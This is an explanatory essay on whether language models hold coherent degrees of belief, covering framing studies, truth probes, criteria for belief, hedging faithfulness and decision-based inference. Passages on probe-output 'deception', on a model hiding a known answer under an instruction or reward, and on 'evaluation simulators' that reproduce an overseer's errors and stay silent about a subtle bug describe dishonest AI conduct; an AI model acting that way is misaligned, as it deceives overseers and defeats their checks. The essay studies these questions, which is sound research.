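The sensitivist could say instead that the wording brings to mind something that favours one city, such as the thought that a country's largest city often isn't its capital. That could change the ratio. But unless she can predict which thought each wording will prompt, she could explain any result this way.

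### Naming one of the options

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, on short cases from law, finance and medicine. In one legal case, a customer wants to take a national chain to a small claims court, but the local branch has closed, and he asks whom to sue. A neutral question asked the model which of four labels applied to the case, and the correct answer was "courts". Other versions kept the same case and labels but named one label in the question, as in "Is this a courts question?" or "This is a consumer question, right?" Some also gave a reason that pointed towards a particular label, such as the customer's dissatisfaction with the shop.

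Accuracy on the neutral question ranged from 55% to 62% across models. It was 70% to 90% when the wording favoured the right label and 48% to 62% when the wording favoured a wrong one. Two models, Mistral 24B and Phi-4, scored one or two percentage points higher with the misleading wording than with the neutral question.

These averages understate the effect of naming a wrong label, because they include questions that only gave a reason for one. On those questions the models scored 67% to 85%, better than on the neutral question, although a misleading reason shouldn't help. The likely explanation is that the templates Kim and colleagues list for these questions name the right label, even when the reason points to a wrong one. The effect is clearer without them:

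| Model | Right label named | Wrong label named | Wrong label named, with a reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% | 35.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% | 58.9% |

The gap between the first two columns is 60 points for Mistral 7B and 6 for Llama 3.1 70B. When the question named a wrong label, the largest model in each of the four families was the most accurate in its family. Adding a reason for the wrong label slightly raised accuracy in eight of the nine models. This counts against the idea that naming a label works by making it more vivid, since a reason in its favour should make it even more so. A simpler explanation is that models tend to agree with what a question suggests. Some agreement is reasonable, because a user who writes "This is a consumer question, right?" reveals an opinion, which is evidence if users are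 usually right.

Kim and colleagues also calculated a strict score, which counts a case only if the model answers every version of it correctly. The score was between 1.4% and 35.2% for multiple-choice questions and 0.0% for all nine models on yes-or-no questions. The design of the yes-or-no test makes the zeros weaker evidence of inconsistency. Each case had about 63 yes-or-no versions, so a model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 4% of the cases. Half of the versions were worded negatively, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?" The scoring treats "no" as the right reply here, but in ordinary English "no" could also mean "no, it isn't".

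The multiple-choice errors were far from independent. If they had been independent, Phi-4 would have passed fewer than one case in a million, but it passed more than a third of them. It apparently kept the same answer in some cases and changed it in others, perhaps the ones where its confidence was low.

The experiment recorded answers, not confidence, so it can't show how far confidence moved. If a model gives "courts" 0.51 and "consumer" 0.49, a tiny shift can reverse its answer. Still, Mistral's gap was 60 points, with the same four labels available throughout. That is larger than the 38 points GPT-4o gained on hard questions when Chhikara supplied a list of options, though the comparison is rough because the models and questions differ. Mistral's gap does show that answers can change a lot when the list of options stays the same.

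### Choosing the right option or eliminating the wrong ones

A model can answer a multiple-choice question by looking for the right option or by eliminating the wrong ones. The options and the correct answer stay the same, but the results may differ if the model judges each option separately. If a model asked for Australia's capital assigns probabilities of 0.40 to Canberra, 0.35 to Sydney and 0.25 to Melbourne, Canberra is the best choice, but the model could eliminate all three cities because each is more likely to be wrong than right.

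Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StateSwap*, compared activations inside two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B, using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they asked for correct or wrong options. Every prompt ended with a token that the models had never seen in training. The activations at that token still reflect the text before it. In Qwen's early layers, the activations from the two kinds of prompt were mixed together. They formed clearly separate groups in the middle layers and were less distinct in the later ones.

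The experimenters then exchanged the activations. While a model was processing a prompt that asked for correct options, they overwrote the new token's activations in the selected layers (11 to 20 in Qwen, 21 to 40 in GLM) with those from the matching prompt about wrong options. They also did the reverse. The table shows accuracy before and after the exchange on a Chinese medical exam and on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. Overlap is the number of questions the model got right under both instructions, as a share of those it got right under at least one:

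| Model and questions | Asked for correct options | Asked for wrong options | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% | 78.1% → 81.6% |
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% | 75.5% → 76.6% |
| GLM, medical | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% | 78.7% → 82.5% |
| GLM, MMLU | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% | 73.0% → 78.2% |

The exchange changed the models' answers, so the activations it replaced can influence those answers. Their content matters too, because overwriting them with zeros or random numbers disrupted the responses much more than the exchange did. But the method breaks easily, since more than 95% of the responses were incoherent or unusable when Gao and colleagues placed the new token earlier in the prompt.

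The rise in accuracy is harder to explain. Each kind of prompt did better with the other's activations, so the benefit didn't come from one instruction producing better activations than the other. The exchange may work somewhat like combining two opinions. On the medical questions, a vote among Qwen's ordinary answers to both kinds of prompt was right 80.2% of the time, almost the same as the 80.3% in the table. The scoring may also have contributed, because each accuracy figure combines two phrasings of the instruction and counts a tie as wrong. Accuracy can therefore rise because the phrasings agree more often, even if neither is right more often.

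The experiment is good evidence that an instruction changes a model's activations in a way that can affect the answer, but not that it changes what the model believes. A model told to list the wrong options has to represent that task somehow to carry it out. Gao and colleagues also found that a classifier could tell apart the activations produced by Chinese and English versions of an instruction, from the early layers to the late ones, and this needn't reflect any difference in belief. They didn't measure confidence. To connect the activations with belief, an experimenter would need to show that exchanging them changes the model's confidence in a particular option, and not only how it does the task.

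### The same answer in different surroundings

Kim and Kang measured confidence and found that the same answers had much higher token probabilities after the prompt that had originally produced them than after a bare question. Most of the increase came from an instruction to give a short guess and nothing else. Adding it to the bare question, while keeping "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply, raised the average token probability from 0.185 to 0.562. Adding the rest of the original prompt, including its request for a probability, raised it to 0.612, and then replacing "Answer:" with "Guess:" raised it to 0.732.

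This is probably because a model often answers a bare question with a full sentence. "Canberra" is then an unlikely first word, even if the model would have reached it after "The capital of Australia is". Asking for a short guess makes the longer reply less likely but gives the model no information about Australia. A multiple-choice test fits this explanation. When every prompt asked for a letter as the answer, changing the context changed the calibration error of the token probabilities by less than 0.06 for four of the five models, though it still made a large difference for Qwen3.5-9B.

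A right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the original prompt. The bare question therefore made token probability less informative as well as lower on average, so rescaling the low figures wouldn't solve the problem.

Models' stated confidence depends on how the answer is written. Kim and Kang gave models two accepted forms of the right answer to trivia questions and asked how likely each was to be correct. Where the forms differed, the models were on average 0.152 more confident in the dataset's standard form. Across all the question sets, they were only 0.056 more confident in the standard right answer than in a plausible wrong answer from another model. When Kim and Kang used the less standard form on the trivia questions, the models were 0.019 less confident in the right answer than in the wrong one.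 Two names for the same person normally count as one alternative, so a change of alternatives could explain this only if the model didn't realise that both names belong to the same person.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. They presented each of a question's four answer options either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. For the six open models, the average difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for phrases such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2 showed differences of 8 to 22 points, and the open models showed the same pattern on questions without listed options. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, since one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

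This result is compatible with the tendency in *Framing QA* to agree with the user's suggestion, because a model could give some weight to that suggestion and more to what looks like its own answer. Doing so might be reasonable if its answers are usually right. Suppose four options seem equally likely, and a source picks one of them. If the source is right 70% of the time and its errors are spread evenly, confidence in that option should rise to 70%, whichever it is. If the source picked a different option in each of four separate conversations, the four figures would add up to 280%, but they would be consistent because each conversation contains different evidence.

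Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the models' confidence in the four options totalled 198% to 315% when the answers appeared to be their own, and 135% to 243% when they came from the user. They treat totals above 100% as a sign of inconsistency, but the example shows that such totals don't prove it. A more worrying result is that the models' confidence generally didn't clearly separate right options from wrong ones. The experimenters had inserted every option in turn, so three-quarters of the models' supposed answers were wrong. The models had no information about this procedure, but they could have made better use of the information they had about the questions.

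Kim and Kang found a much smaller preference for a model's own answer when they didn't tell the model whose answer it was. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own answer only 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. This difference may exist because its own answer was more plausible to it, which would also explain why it gave that answer.

### Measures that stay stable by ignoring the answer

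Minor paraphrases have much less effect. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten measures of confidence on 11 models. They kept each question fixed and worded the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". For each question, they compared confidence only across wordings that produced answers with the same meaning. Their robustness score is one minus the average standard deviation of confidence. If confidence in the answer "Canberra" were 0.58 under half of the wordings and 0.62 under the others, the standard deviation would be 0.02 and the score 0.98. The ten measures scored between 0.89 and 0.99 on a set of science questions and a set of general factual questions.

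This is compatible with the large shift Kim and Kang found, because all ten instructions asked only for a short answer. The average could also hide a few large changes. If confidence swung between 0.9 and 0.4 on 4% of the questions and stayed the same on the rest, the score would be 0.99.

A confidence measure can also be stable because it gives every answer to a question the same value. To check for this, Xia and colleagues measured how much more confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. For stated confidence, the extra difference was only 0.03 on the science questions and 0.07 on the factual ones. For the probability of "true", it was larger, at 0.18 and 0.25. For a probe that read the activations before the model had answered, it was zero on both, because the probe's reading could not depend on the answer.

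They also simulated a measure that ignored the answers and reported only how easy each question was. It still had a calibration error of 0.01 and gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one 83% of the time. If it gave Canberra 0.60, it would also give Sydney 0.60. A coherent believer can't have both credences, since only one city can be the capital. Calibration and stability under paraphrase therefore can't establish that a measure picks out the model's credence in a particular answer.

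### Deciding what kind of effect it is

When rewording changes a model's confidence, the new wording may have changed what the prompt asks, made a new possibility salient or interfered with the measurement. Different evidence supports each explanation.

A careful reader should be able to tell from the prompt alone whether it asks something different. Kim and colleagues also tested a simulated household robot, controlled by GPT-4.1 mini. Some instructions told it to put a candle and other objects on the living room table "for decoration", and others "for clearing the table". The second purpose conflicts with the instruction, so a robot that hesitates may have understood it. On average, the robot completed 58% of a task when the purpose was fitting and 53% when it was misleading. For the negative yes-or-no questions, an experimenter could ask for the label instead of a "yes" or "no". Any effect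 that then disappeared probably came from the ambiguity of those words.

To show that a possibility has become salient, the experimenter should identify it beforehand and then mention it in an otherwise neutral prompt. If the possibility is responsible, the mention alone should shift confidence about as much as the original wording did. The shift should also appear in more than one measure, and if the wording only adds a possibility, the ratios between the other answers should stay the same. None of these studies ran this test. The effect of naming a wrong label is a poor candidate for a salience effect, because the label was already on the list and adding a reason in its favour usually didn't strengthen the effect.

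A fault in the measurement should affect one measure but not the others. The shift that Kim and Kang found after the request for a short guess probably comes from such a fault. An experimenter could check by collecting many full replies to both prompts and grouping them by meaning. If 60% of the replies meant "Canberra" in each case, the model's tendency to give that answer would have stayed the same while the probability of the word changed. If the share rose from 20% to 60%, a fault in the token measure couldn't fully explain the shift.

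The preference for a model's own answers appeared in all three measures that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used, so a fault in one measure probably didn't cause it. The model may instead be treating its apparent earlier answer as evidence. An experimenter could test this by telling the model, in both versions, that someone had picked the answer at random, which would remove any reason to trust its own supposed answer more than the user's. If the preference remained, and the model also took greater risks on answers that appeared to be its own, this would be good evidence of a real inconsistency, because its confidence in the same answer would differ without any relevant difference in the evidence or the alternatives.

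## Comparing what models say with their internal states

A model's reply depends on how the prompt is worded, so comparing replies can't always show whether the model's confidence has changed. The model's activations are another source of evidence. If they carried a stable signal of whether Canberra is Australia's capital, an experimenter could compare that signal with the model's replies. Researchers look for such signals with truth probes, which are classifiers that use a model's activations to estimate whether a statement is true.

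### How a truth probe works

The experimenter starts with statements she can label as true or false, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia". She runs each one through the model and records the activations at its last token in a chosen layer. Information in these networks flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole statement. She then trains a classifier on these activations alone, without the text, to output a number near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones.

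A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. Real models have thousands of activations per token, but suppose there are two, with weights of 1.5 and −0.8, and *b* is 0. If the Canberra statement produces activations of 2 and 1, the total is 2.2 and the probe outputs 0.90. If the Sydney statement produces 0.4 and 1, the total is −0.2 and the output is 0.45.

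The last step is to test the probe on new topics, because a probe trained and tested on cities might only have learned which place names go together. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) describes a typical procedure. For each layer, the experimenters trained a probe on 5,000 examples, checked it on 1,000 and tested it on another 5,000, leaving out a different pair of topics each time.

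A probe's output can differ from the model's credence even when the probe is well calibrated. Suppose 100 statements produce nearly identical activations and 80 of them are true. The usual training penalty is smallest if the probe outputs 0.8 for all of them, so a well-trained probe tends to be calibrated, at least on statements like those in its training set. But 0.8 is the probability an observer should assign given the activations, and the model itself might be more or less confident. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by listening to an uncle who is always wrong. If the uncle's tips instead fell 90% of the time, a forecaster relying only on them should give each a 10% chance of rising, however confident the uncle was.

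The outputs needn't be coherent either. In the toy example, the probe gives Canberra 0.90 and Sydney 0.45, although at most one of them can be the capital.

### The first probes and their failures

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained an early truth probe on Facebook's OPT model, using 6,084 statements on six topics. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, with fairly impressive results. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and added a set of statements about capitals. Their probes classified 69% to 97% of the statements correctly, depending on the topic and the layer.

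They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts fell from 81–83% to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that completely ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, so these probes weren't ignoring it completely. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

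Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a property that merely coincides with truth in the training data, such as being true and containing no negation. Adding more negated examples to the training data would rule out that property but not others, such as being commonly believed or appearing in textbooks, because experimenters can only train probes on statements whose truth is settled, and most of those are in textbooks.

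Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It uses pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and looks for a signal that behaves as truth should. If the probe outputs *p*⁺ for the statement and *p*⁻ for the negation, its penalty is:

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is smallest when the two outputs sum to 1. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, but it also makes the outputs useless as credences. The penalty is 0.16 for outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 but only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01, so training pushes the probe towards extreme values even if the model is unsure. At best, the outputs show which statement the model treats as true.

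When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this method on simple statements and their negations, the probes achieved a low penalty by detecting which statement contained the negation. Their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because the method doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so the experimenter can choose whichever gives the higher accuracy.

Later probes have done better. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one by Bürger and colleagues that used layer 12 activations in Llama-3-8B to classify clearly true and clearly false statements with 94% accuracy. In small models like this one, the middle layers were the most informative. Levinstein and Herrmann had looked only at late layers, the 52nd, 56th and last of 60, which may partly explain the failure they found.

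### When the probe and the output disagree

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, asked why a model sometimes gives a wrong answer when a probe of the same model gives the right one. Earlier researchers had compared this to lying. In one example, the question is whether Sting is a police officer. The model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 20%, but the probe gives "yes" only a 10% chance of being correct.

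They compared probes with output probabilities on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and also tried a weighted average of the two. The questions were general yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science questions with two options (SciQ) and statements to classify as true or false (CREAK):

| Model and questions | Output | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
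| GPT-J, BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| GPT2-XL, SciQ | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| GPT-J, SciQ | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| GPT2-XL, CREAK | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| GPT-J, CREAK | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probes were always more accurate than the models' outputs, but this comparison favours the probes because they were trained on many labelled examples and the models were not. When the experimenters trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, its outputs were more accurate than the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 on BoolQ.

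Liu, Casper and colleagues sorted the disagreements between output and probe by the probability each gave the right answer. They call a case "deception" when the output is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right, without implying that the model intends to deceive. In "confabulation", the output is confidently wrong but the probe is unsure. For example, if the output gave the right answer, Canberra, a probability of 0.20, a probe reading of 0.80 would indicate deception and one of 0.50 confabulation. "Heterogeneity" means that the probe does better on some questions and the output on others.

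On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare, and the output was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse. Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", but it also produced many in which the probe was wrong. The models' outputs on CREAK were barely better than chance. Liu, Casper and colleagues used only one prompt for each set of questions, and they think a better prompt would probably have changed the CREAK result.

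Averaging the probe with the output led to a gain on SciQ, so the output apparently contained information about the answer that the probe had missed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the probe reads what the model really believes while the output hides it, because then the output should add nothing to the probe.

### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

These failures led Herrmann and Levinstein, who think models might have beliefs, to ask what conditions a representation found by a probe must meet to count as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four, and a representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

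**Accuracy** requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform well, and an inaccurate representation couldn't do that. The label-free probes that scored 50% to 57% on simple facts fail this condition.

**Coherence** requires the representation to follow the rules of logic and probability, at least roughly, and to give the same result when a sentence is rephrased. It must also work for sentences joined by words such as "and". Probes like Azaria and Mitchell's were accurate but not coherent, since they often misjudged the negations of statements they had judged correctly. Coherence isn't enough by itself, because a representation of what is true in a consistent fictional world, such as one where Sydney is the capital of Australia, would also be coherent.

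**Uniformity** requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects. Marks and Tegmark's experiments provide some evidence against this, because the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was different for negated statements. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical requirement. If we had a theory that predicted where to look for each kind of belief, a representation whose location in the network varied could still be uniform enough.

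**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. Suppose it is raining and a model recommends taking an umbrella rather than a newspaper or an apple. The experimenter shifts the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the scale. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the representation. If it still recommends the umbrella for the same reason, the representation fails the test, even if a probe can read it perfectly.

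All four conditions concern a model's beliefs at one time. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model may temporarily update its beliefs on information in a prompt, but they leave open how beliefs should change during a conversation because they find both the philosophy and the evidence less clear there. If a probe's reading for Canberra falls from 0.90 to 0.60 after the prompt describes a plausible rival, the drop violates none of the conditions, though the same difference between two paraphrases would count against coherence.

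Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions with linear probes. They probed both the main stream of activations that runs through a network's layers and single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy. Shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which is evidence for the use condition. Probes trained on diverse data found directions that were consistent across domains, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard argue that they support attributing beliefs to models on some functionalist theories, which define belief by the role it plays.

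This evidence is much better than what existed in 2023, but the weak result is for the condition that matters most when comparing a probe with a statement. If a model's stated confidence in Canberra is 95% and the probe reads 0.60, the gap means little if the probe might have read 0.85 for an equivalent sentence. The result on use also needs careful interpretation, because shifting activations could change a model's answers by making it more inclined to agree or disagree, regardless of what it represents as true. That explanation would be less plausible for a change in a practical recommendation, like the one about the umbrella, than for a change from "true" to "false".

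### Whether hedging reflects internal confidence

In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) examined whether models use phrases such as "probably" and "fairly certain" consistently. For each phrase, they calculated how often the answers containing it were right. GPT-4o, for example, used "fairly certain" 31 times on one set of questions and was right 20 of those times, or about 65%.

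They did this for seven models and seven sets of questions. The values carried over well to new questions from the same set, with an average calibration error of 0.08, but the error rose to 0.18 when they applied values from one set to another. Asking the models for a percentage produced an error of 0.17. The order of the phrases also varied between sets. Agreement between the rankings from two sets averaged 0.21, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and the best model scored 0.37. The more accurate models were generally more consistent.

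This study compares phrases with accuracy, so it can't show whether the phrases match the model's internal confidence. Suppose a model says "probably" exactly when its internal confidence is 70%, and those answers are right 90% of the time on easy questions and 50% of the time on hard ones. "Probably" would then have very different values on the two sets because the model was poorly calibrated, even though the phrase always matched its internal confidence. The unstable rankings are harder to explain this way, but they could still arise if the model were overconfident by different amounts on different topics.

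Other researchers compare wording with internal confidence directly. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives the standard measure of how faithful a response is:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} |\text{dec}(s_l) - \text{conf}(s_l)|$$

*L* is the number of sentences, dec is how decisive a sentence sounds, and conf is the model's internal confidence in it. Suppose a model flatly states that Canberra is the capital (decisiveness 1.0) with an internal confidence of 0.60, and adds that Canberra is probably smaller than Sydney (decisiveness 0.7) with a confidence of 0.90. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0.4 and 0.2, so the response scores 0.70.

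Another language model usually rates how decisive an answer sounds. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated closely with people's ratings for short texts (0.88). Internal confidence here is usually estimated from other answers the model being tested might have given, rather than from a probe. *MetaFaith* (2025), for instance, describes collecting these answers with beam search, which keeps the 20 most probable continuations as it builds up an answer.

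A simple average of these scores would be misleadingly high for a model that never hedged but was nearly always confident. Yona and colleagues therefore group answers by internal confidence and average across the groups. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5 if its confidence covers the whole range, because its score in each group equals its confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) explains that 1 means a perfect match, 0.5 means that wording and confidence are unrelated, and 0 means that the model hedges exactly when it should be decisive.

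Yona and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models fail to convey their confidence accurately in words. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models' hedges were a poor guide to whether their answers were right, although carefully designed prompts made the hedges competitive with other measures. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites evidence that models hedge little because they favour helpful, decisive answers. It also describes how training on examples with hedges matched to the model's uncertainty improved the model's hedging.

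If a model rarely hedges, its flat assertions are weak evidence of high internal confidence, but a hedge such as "probably" may still be a useful sign of doubt. Suppose a model has high internal confidence in 60% of its answers, and it states 98% of those answers and 90% of the others without hedging. A flat answer then raises the chance of high confidence only from 60% to 62%, while a hedge lowers it to 23%.

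The faithfulness score also depends on a disputed view of assertion. It counts an unhedged "Canberra" at 60% confidence as a serious mismatch because the answer sounds certain. If Mandelkern and Dorst are right that speakers can properly assert things without being highly confident in them, the model may have answered properly, since Canberra was its best answer. Measuring how decisive an answer sounds is still useful, because a user who takes it as certain will trust it too much.

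### What a gap could mean

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, while a probe gives the statement that Canberra is the capital a reading of 0.90. To support the suspicion that the model knows the answer and is hiding it, an experimenter would need a probe that met all four conditions, and evidence that some instruction or reward led the model to answer "Sydney". If the answer changed to "Canberra" once she removed that instruction or reward, while the probe's reading stayed the same, insincerity would be a reasonable explanation.

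Often the probe will be at fault instead. A probe trained on short statements may misread the activations from a quiz, since Gao and colleagues found that an instruction alone can change them. A probe can also miss information that is present. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), linear probes performed near chance at predicting a reasoning model's final answer from single points in its chain of reasoning, but probes that could combine information from many tokens succeeded.

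A model's output may also disagree with a probe because the output is the most probable of several answers, whereas the probe classifies a single statement as true or false. If a model assigns a probability of 0.40 to Canberra being Australia's capital, 0.35 to Sydney and 0.25 to other cities, its best answer is "Canberra", but a perfect probe would classify "Canberra is the capital" as more likely false than true because 0.40 is below 0.5. An experimenter can check for this by running the probe on the same statement for every candidate city and seeing whether the model's answer has the highest reading.

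Output measurements and probes may use different text, even for a yes-or-no question. Liu, Casper and colleagues measured the model's output after the question alone, but their probe read its activations after the question and a proposed answer. Recognising a correct answer can be easier than producing it, so some of the probe's advantage might disappear if researchers showed the model each answer and asked whether it was correct.

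The model might instead have no single belief about the capital. One part of the network might carry information that favours Canberra, while another part, with more influence on the answer, favours Sydney. Liu, Casper and colleagues think that different pathways like these explain most of the disagreements they found. If the model is divided in this way, neither the probe nor the output truly measures its credence. Its answer doesn't misreport a belief, but the lack of a settled belief is itself a failure of coherence. If the question stayed the same, a change in the alternatives under consideration wouldn't excuse that failure.

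### Whether feedback can guarantee honest answers

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by training models to report their beliefs honestly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that one natural way of doing this can't be guaranteed to work. They define an answer as honest if the model, given what it has observed, considers no other answer more probable. With the probabilities above, "Canberra" is the honest answer to "Which city is the capital?" even though the model's credence in it is only 0.40. This definition resembles the view that a belief is one's best answer, and it doesn't require the model to hedge.

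In one of their examples, a model learns to judge whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer rewards it for agreeing with her verdicts. Suppose she makes no mistakes on the training examples but would miss a subtle bug elsewhere. An honest model and an "evaluation simulator", which predicts what she would say, give the same answers throughout training and so earn the same reward. They differ only on code with the subtle bug, which the honest model reports and the evaluation simulator does not. If the training method selects only for performance on the training examples, it may produce either model.

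A second theorem covers an engineer who makes mistakes during training. If those mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn, the model earns the most reward by reproducing them. Every model that maximises its reward is then an evaluation simulator, and none is honest.

The proofs assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that each question clearly refers to one of them, and that the model isn't mistaken about what it observes. They also assume that the model behaves optimally in every situation the theorem covers. Dropping the assumption of shared variables would probably make the problem harder, because it would be unclear what would count as an honest answer to some questions.

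The assumption that training does not favor any one of several equally successful models is more open to challenge. A real training method might tend to produce honest models because they are simpler or easier to reach. The theorem shows only that dishonesty is possible when the engineer's training verdicts are perfect, not how likely it is.

Friedl and colleagues suggest using evidence from inside the model as feedback, which could distinguish an honest model from a simulator that behaves identically in training. But a truth probe learns from human labels, which raises a similar problem because the labels don't separate what is true from what the experimenter thinks is true. She can add popular misconceptions, such as the belief that Sydney is Australia's capital, to check that the probe isn't tracking common opinion, but she can't run this check with her own mistakes because she doesn't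 know what they are.

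## Predicting a model's decisions from a single degree of belief

Training a truth probe requires labelled statements, and the labels reflect the experimenter's own opinions. A model's decisions provide evidence without such labels. If a model has a credence of 0.6 that Canberra is Australia's capital, that number should help explain the percentage it states, the bets it accepts and the city where it books a hotel for someone visiting the capital. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder tested whether one hidden number per case could predict a model's answers to many differently worded questions.

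### Sixteen answers about one uncertain fact

Each case concerned an unknown yes-or-no fact, and there were 500 cases of each of three kinds. In the medical cases, the model read a real patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. Other cases came from Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. The rest described survey experiments with two conditions, and the unknown was whether the first would produce the higher average result.

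Nine models answered 16 questions about every case. Three questions asked how likely the fact was, as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 described four decisions in three ways each. For one of these decisions, the model had to:

- screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%;
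- accept or decline a bet that gained 4 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 point if not;
- decide whether to screen, given that missing an ill patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one.

At a credence of *p*, the bet gains an average of 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1 points, which is positive when *p* is above 20%. Someone who cares only about the average result should therefore give the same answer to all three. The other decisions had thresholds of 5%, 10% and one-third.

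Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For each yes-or-no decision *j*, the chance of a "yes" depends on *z* as follows:

$$\log\frac{P_j(\text{yes})}{1-P_j(\text{yes})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Since β must be positive, a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely, and a larger β makes the change from "no" to "yes" more abrupt. The model's threshold for that decision is the value of *z* at which the two answers are equally likely. If the threshold is 0.2 and β is 2, the model says "yes" 16% of the time when *z* is 0.1, 50% when it is 0.2 and 80% when it is one-third. The percentages a model states may vary, but their average must equal *z*, which puts the hidden number on the probability scale.

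The formula is deliberately simple because a flexible enough one could fit any behaviour. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves and a second hidden number, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

### How well one number predicts

They fitted the formula to some of the cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they estimated *z* from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then estimated *z* from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. Their main score is how often the prediction correctly ranks two cases that a model answered differently, so guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.80 and 0.95 and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. Those models' chance of saying "yes" rose only weakly and unevenly with *z*, while the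 strongest models came close to switching from "no" to "yes" at a specific value of *z*.

The harder tests used wordings and subjects to which the formula had not been fitted. To predict a model's bets, for example, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula only to the model's answers about thresholds and error costs. They also fitted it to two kinds of case and predicted the third, and then combined both tests. For the strongest models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, accuracy dropped considerably. Successful predictions here are better evidence of a common degree of belief than those in the original test, because the formula could not capture a model's habits with the new wording.

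A model can rank cases correctly even if its figures disagree with each other. For example, a model that always stated 90% when it bet as if its credence were 60% could still rank every patient correctly. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the thresholds that the models followed with those they were instructed to use. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the instructed ones in all three wordings, while those of Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further away and varied with the wording. Models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision, which could be a framing effect or an aversion to risk. Either way, a weak model's answers can depend on one underlying number and still conflict when we take them literally. The small Qwen models that stated 90% or more and then passed on the question may be an example.

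For the strongest models, a single stated percentage gave more than 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got by inferring *z* from every answer except the one they were predicting. It predicted much less well for weak models.

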